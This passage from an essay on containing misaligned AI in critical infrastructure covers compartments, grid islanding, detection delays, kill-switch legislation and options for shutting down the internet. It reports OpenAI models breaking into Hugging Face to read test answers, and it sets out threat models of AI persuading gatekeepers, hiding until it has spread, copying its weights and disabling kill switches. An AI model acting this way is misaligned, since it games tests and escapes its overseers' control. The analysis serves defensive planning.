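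Engineers sometimes use two different programs to check each other. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system that controls parts of the wings and disconnects when its two programs disagree, and a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its programs disagree. Both systems can stop safely, but a power grid often can't, because disconnecting customers is itself a loss. Comparing two programs also misses any fault they share.

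Some cheaper measures provide part of the benefit. Operators who share a supplier can install each update in one compartment and wait before installing it elsewhere. This would have limited the CrowdStrike outage, because the fault appeared almost immediately. Waiting would do little against a model that behaves well until a chosen date. Keeping enough trained staff to run some compartments without AI protects against every shared model, but it gives up much of the labour saving that AI was meant to provide.

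### Persuading the people who guard a boundary

Someone has to decide which firewall rules to change, which devices may enter a control room and which of an agent's requests to approve. An AI system that can persuade that person doesn't have to defeat the boundary between compartments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On questions of UK policy, the models shifted opinions by about 14 percentage points relative to a neutral conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had time to prepare and a chance of large prizes, shifted them by about 8. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

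The models' advantage seemed to come from how much information they gave. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting how much an AI system can write to the people who guard a boundary might therefore help, much as Lampson suggested limiting the rate of a leak, but the system would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

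Covert persuasion had much less effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some voters, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, support had moved by about 1 percentage point, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of attitudes showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, and those whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it were not persuaded more.

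Covert influence can be stronger when people ask an AI system to help them choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people picked a book using a search engine or an AI agent. When the agents tried to persuade them, people were nearly three times as likely to pick a book that the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored.

Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested people whose job was to refuse requests. Their participants had no security training, no written procedure and no colleague to consult, and they risked at most £1. Staff who could lose their jobs should be harder to persuade, but they may ask an AI system about the network every day, which would give it frequent chances to persuade them. The effect on opinions in the first study faded from about 13 points to 2 within months, but a brief effect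 could be enough, because a person needs only a minute to open a connection.

An attacker may need only one person to give in, so average effects are the wrong measure in any case. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of giving in, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If a change needs two people's approval and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both people in a given pair give in is 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of their mistakes have a common cause, such as the same convincing story about an emergency, that chance rises to about 1 in 925 under the beta-factor model. The second person is still very useful, but less so if both get their information from the same AI system.

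### Harms that leave the infrastructure

The measure of damage used so far, D, includes only the infrastructure's own value. A misaligned AI system might also start harm that continues without further infrastructure. A design could therefore keep D within its 5% bound without placing a comparable limit on total harm.

A pathogen is the most serious example. Separate networks could make it harder for an AI system to reach laboratory equipment or order materials, which would make a release less likely or delay it. After a release, the pathogen would spread through contact between people, which firewalls do not affect. If cases doubled every week, a four-week delay would mean one-sixteenth as many cases on any given date early in the epidemic. The epidemic would still eventually reach about the same size unless people used those weeks to prepare.

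Once a secret is published, anyone can copy it and nobody can recall every copy. Dividing infrastructure into compartments can limit what leaks. If each of 20 compartments stores only its own passwords, an intruder in one can't publish the other 19 sets, and the owner can change the passwords that leaked. But nobody can change a dangerous scientific method after it leaks, or quickly rebuild a grid whose weak points have become public.

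Copied model weights would let a misaligned AI system run on computers outside its operators' control. Shutting down the original would not stop the copy, which could then attack other compartments from outside. A slow connection can greatly delay the copying because the files are large. If the weights take up one terabyte, sending them at one megabit per second takes about 93 days. A 100-page document of plain text would take about two seconds over the same link. Limiting the data rate therefore helps protect weights but does almost nothing to protect short secrets. Even for weights, it only slows the transfer and does not restrict what a complete copy can do afterwards.

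Harm that spreads beyond the infrastructure can also return to it. A severe epidemic could make the staff of all 20 compartments ill in the same month, which would be a common-mode failure even if every compartment used different software.

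## Detecting the problem and cutting connections in time

Operators who want to keep the benefits of connection can leave their compartments joined and separate them only in an emergency. Unlike a permanent boundary, an emergency boundary gives no protection until people or automatic devices have noticed a problem, diagnosed it well enough to act, decided to disconnect the compartments, and done so. Each compartment then has to run alone, and operators eventually have to reconnect it without letting the harm back in. The seventh premise is that the compartments are separated before the harm has spread too far.

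### What a day of delay costs

Suppose some harm doubles every d days and that T days pass before the cut. Harm that starts at H₀ then grows to

H = H₀ × 2^(T/d).

If the harm doubles daily, a one-day delay doubles it and an eleven-day delay multiplies it by 2,048. OpenAI took eleven days to detect the models that escaped its tests in July 2026, although there is no evidence that the harm in that case doubled daily.

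In the running example of 1,000 sites, let the harm start at one site and spread at random while all 20 compartments are connected. A cut stops it from reaching new compartments, but it can still destroy every compartment that it has already entered:

| Delay before the cut | Sites affected at the cut | Compartments entered, on average | Share of all sites that can still be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
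| None | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 day | 2 | about 2 | 10% |
| 3 days | 8 | about 7 | 34% |
| 5 days | 32 | about 16 | 81% |
| 7 days | 128 | 20 | 100% |

After five days the harm has reached only 3% of the sites, but it's almost too late to cut connections. The deadline would be later if the harm mostly stayed near where it started, and earlier if it doubled every hour.

A delay counts the same at any step, so operators gain most by shortening the slowest one. For example, a breaker that opens in a tenth of a second is of little use if its owner takes a week to decide to open it.

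### Noticing and diagnosing

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and that Hugging Face shut them out two days later, after its own monitoring caught them. By then the models had read the test answers they were looking for, which reportedly took only hours, so the cutoff came too late to protect the answers.

On 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know who the intruder was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. Defenders can therefore cut a connection without knowing who is on the other end, as long as they know which connection to cut. Safeguards on commercial AI models also made diagnosis harder. They blocked Hugging Face's requests to analyse its records because the records contained attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own computers instead. An infrastructure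 operator that had just cut its outside connections would need a model on site anyway.

Governments may need to know the source of an attack before they respond. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source was a key need because it shaped the international response.

Attackers are leaving defenders less time to detect an attack and cut connections. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports a CISA alert of 30 November about tools that let AI agents carry out attacks. According to the alert, these tools increase attackers' speed and the number of organizations they target, but don't change their techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. Existing ways of recognizing an attack should therefore still work if defenders act on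 them sooner.

### An attacker that waits

Instruments detect an overloaded power line immediately, but a misaligned AI system can avoid causing any damage until it has spread to many compartments. Suppose it enters one new compartment a day without making any noticeable changes, then attacks from all 20 on the twentieth day. A rule that cuts every connection at the first visible damage would not help, even if it worked instantly, because the system would no longer need the connections.

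Operators have to look for the intruder instead of the damage. In this example, the attacker spends 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 compartment-days in hiding. If each compartment it occupies has an independent 2% chance per day of finding it, its chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 2%. If the daily chance of detection is 0.2%, its chance of staying hidden rises to 68%. Modest but regular searches can therefore catch a slow attacker, unless every compartment uses the same detection software with the same blind spot. A faster attacker gives operators fewer chances to find it, but may be more conspicuous.

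Another defence is to replace machines on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects they are compromised. This works only if the replacements are clean, and it doesn't help if the operator reinstalls the same misaligned AI model on them.

### Splitting a power grid on purpose

Emergency separation has a longer history in power grids. In deliberate islanding, engineers choose where to split the grid instead of leaving it to whichever relays happen to trip, as in the blackouts of 2003, 2006 and 2025. They try to keep generators that swing together during a disturbance in the same island, because generators that swing against each other may fall out of step. They also prefer a boundary that little power is crossing, so that each island starts with generation close to demand. They then have to open all the lines on that boundary at almost the same time.

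An island that starts short of power has very little time. Its frequency initially falls at a rate of

f × s / (2H),

where f is the normal frequency, s is the shortage as a share of the running generators' capacity, and H measures inertia, as the number of seconds for which the generators' spinning parts could supply full output from stored energy. With f = 50 Hz, H = 4 seconds and a 10% shortage, the frequency falls by about 0.6 Hz per second. If automatic load shedding starts at 49 Hz, it has 1.6 seconds before it must act. With a 60% shortage and half the inertia, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in 0.13 seconds and keeps falling at the same speed, so the island may collapse before enough breakers have opened.

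South Australia has experienced both outcomes. In September 2016 a storm damaged its power lines, many wind farms cut their output, and the overloaded connection to neighbouring Victoria disconnected. The frequency fell too fast for load shedding to save the grid, and the whole state lost power. Neither of the two services under contract to restart the grid unaided worked as planned, so operators relied on power from Victoria. In January 2020 another storm brought down the connection, but South Australia was exporting power at the time and so began with a surplus. It ran as an island for 17 days.

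Neither separation was deliberate, but Mumbai has a scheme designed to disconnect it from a failing regional grid. In October 2020 most of Mumbai lost power anyway, because its own power stations were producing much less than the city was using.

Simulations are more encouraging. In 2006, Bo Yang, Vijay Vittal and Gerald Heydt simulated the 2003 blackout and found that a planned split of the grid could have contained it. But they knew which disturbance was coming, whereas the official investigators found no warning sign that would have prompted neighbouring regions to disconnect in time. The simulation is therefore better evidence for where to split the grid than for whether anyone would have done so.

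Operators who island a system during a cyberattack must also be prepared to lose remote support and data. Nozomi Networks' *CI Fortify* describes joint guidance from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States on isolating vital industrial systems under attack and keeping essential services running while disconnected. Nozomi sells monitoring equipment for such systems, so it has an interest in the subject. An operator can test fairly cheaply whether a compartment can run alone by disconnecting it on a quiet day.

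Reconnection is a separate risk. Grid engineers have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of two islands before joining them. They can confirm all of these with instruments, but no instrument can confirm that an intruder has left a computer network. If one infected site remains and the harm still doubles daily, reconnecting too early restarts the growth shown in the table above.

### China's circuit breaker

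Stock exchanges also use automatic cuts. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell or rose by 5%, and for the rest of the day if the move reached 7%. The index fell far enough that day to trigger both halts. On 7 January it did so again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening, after four trading days.

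Critics blame a "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt approaching rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger it. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who had waited out the first halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Hui Chen and colleagues later built a theoretical model in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

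The regulator accepted that the circuit breaker had some magnet effect and did more harm than good, but denied that it was the main cause of the fall. Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Shares also kept falling later that month without the breaker, which supports the regulator's view, though the breaker may still have made the fall worse on the two days it operated.

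Experience in the United States suggests that the design of trading halts matters. A 7% fall halted trading on four days in March 2020, but the market never reached the next threshold of 13%, and an industry working group found no significant magnet effect. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

People and AI systems, unlike electricity, can react to a cut they expect. A region that expects its neighbours to disconnect may hold back power they need, and an AI system that knows the threshold for disconnection can stay just below it or attack before the cut. Keeping the exact threshold secret would make this harder, but operators on both sides of the boundary need to know it to prepare.

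### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. The document is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

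The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions falls outside this definition. The distinction helps investigators, but someone watching an agent misbehave can't immediately tell which case it is and shouldn't delay acting to find out. A near-miss, meaning an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, is also a reason to act, so the practices apply even without visible damage.

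Much of the preparation is meant to save time later. Developers should decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, automate the enforcement of those decisions, build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and run drills. They should also limit which parts of the network an agent can reach and assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Before letting an agent resume work, they should verify and strengthen its containment.

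*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want senior executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. People are too slow to catch a fast incident, but an AI monitor may have the same flaw as the model it watches. An automatic system could cut the connections first, which is usually reversible. Executives would then have time to hear about the risks before deciding whether to restart.

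### The AI Kill Switch Act

The agencies can't compel anyone to follow their practices. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require developers to be able to stop their models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

A bipartisan House bill would require large developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*).

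Under the bill described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring. Reports triggered by deaths or damage would come too late against an attacker that waits, but the last two events could trigger a report before any damage. Developers would not have to report events during structured testing. The July incident, which the sponsors cite in support of the bill, began in such a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

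A kill switch may also fail when someone uses it. Semafor notes that models can copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives or disable the switch, and that people have already caught them attempting all three. A switch that works would cut off every customer who relies on the model. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about business continuity, which is greatest where a power or water company can no longer operate without the model.

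### Shutting down the internet

If an AI system had already spread around the world, stopping one developer's copies would not be enough. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, examines three extreme responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, the power grid could suffer severe damage, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be viable.

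Shutting down the internet could hinder an AI system from copying itself and coordinating its copies, but each method has serious weaknesses:

| Method | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that networks announce to each other | Control of nearly all the largest network providers, most of them probably outside the United States | A capable AI system might set up other routes |
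| Shut down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 operators, nine of them with headquarters in the United States | Stored copies would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Action at hundreds of sites around the world | Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain |

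Vermeer considers the root servers perhaps the easiest target, and thinks a complete physical disconnection would be impossible to achieve in any useful amount of time. Disabling 10 to 20 of the largest exchange points and some key cables might still disrupt most traffic. All three methods would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control, and would at best contain the AI system. People would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

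The remaining option is to release specialized AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too. Overall, Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments need to plan before a crisis.

This is a strong argument against relying on a last-minute global cut, but not against emergency separation in general. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, and suggests they would probably work better if authorities could identify specific targets. The internet is hard to switch off largely because its builders gave it so many alternative routes, but the owner of a compartment can choose to have only a few connections and practise cutting them.

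### False alarms and the authority to cut

Operators who cut connections at every alarm will often do so unnecessarily. Suppose a real incident happens once in ten years, and a detector catches 99% of real incidents but also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. In ten years there will be about 36 false alarms and one real one, so only 2.6% of alarms are real. Cutting every time is then worthwhile on average only if a timely cut during a real incident prevents at least 38 times as much loss as each cut causes. If each cut loses €10 million in service, a timely one would have to prevent about €380 million of damage.

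A second check that takes an hour, removes nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real one would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 21% and lower the required ratio from 38 to about 5. Harm that doubles daily would grow by only 3% during that hour. But if the harm doubles every ten minutes, it would grow 64-fold, and operators would do better to cut the connections first and check afterwards.

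Shutting off a data link for an hour by mistake usually does far less harm than disconnecting a major power line. An automatic system could therefore cut data links on weak evidence and leave power lines to people or to relays that measure electrical danger directly. An adaptive adversary might still trigger false alarms on purpose, either because the cuts themselves do damage or because frustrated operators may switch the detector off.

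Authority over these connections is divided. In North America, reliability standards already give grid control-room staff the authority to cut off customers when the grid is in danger. A company can disconnect its own networks, and a developer can stop the models it hosts. The Kill Switch Act would let the US government order a developer to act, but it would not put anyone in charge of a connection between two companies or two countries. Either side can usually cut such a connection alone, but it may protect itself at the expense of leaving its neighbour short of power. Neighbours can agree beforehand on who may cut, on what evidence, and how much power or data each must be able to do without. Without such an agreement, an engineer who suspects an attack may lose critical hours looking for someone willing to take responsibility for the cut.
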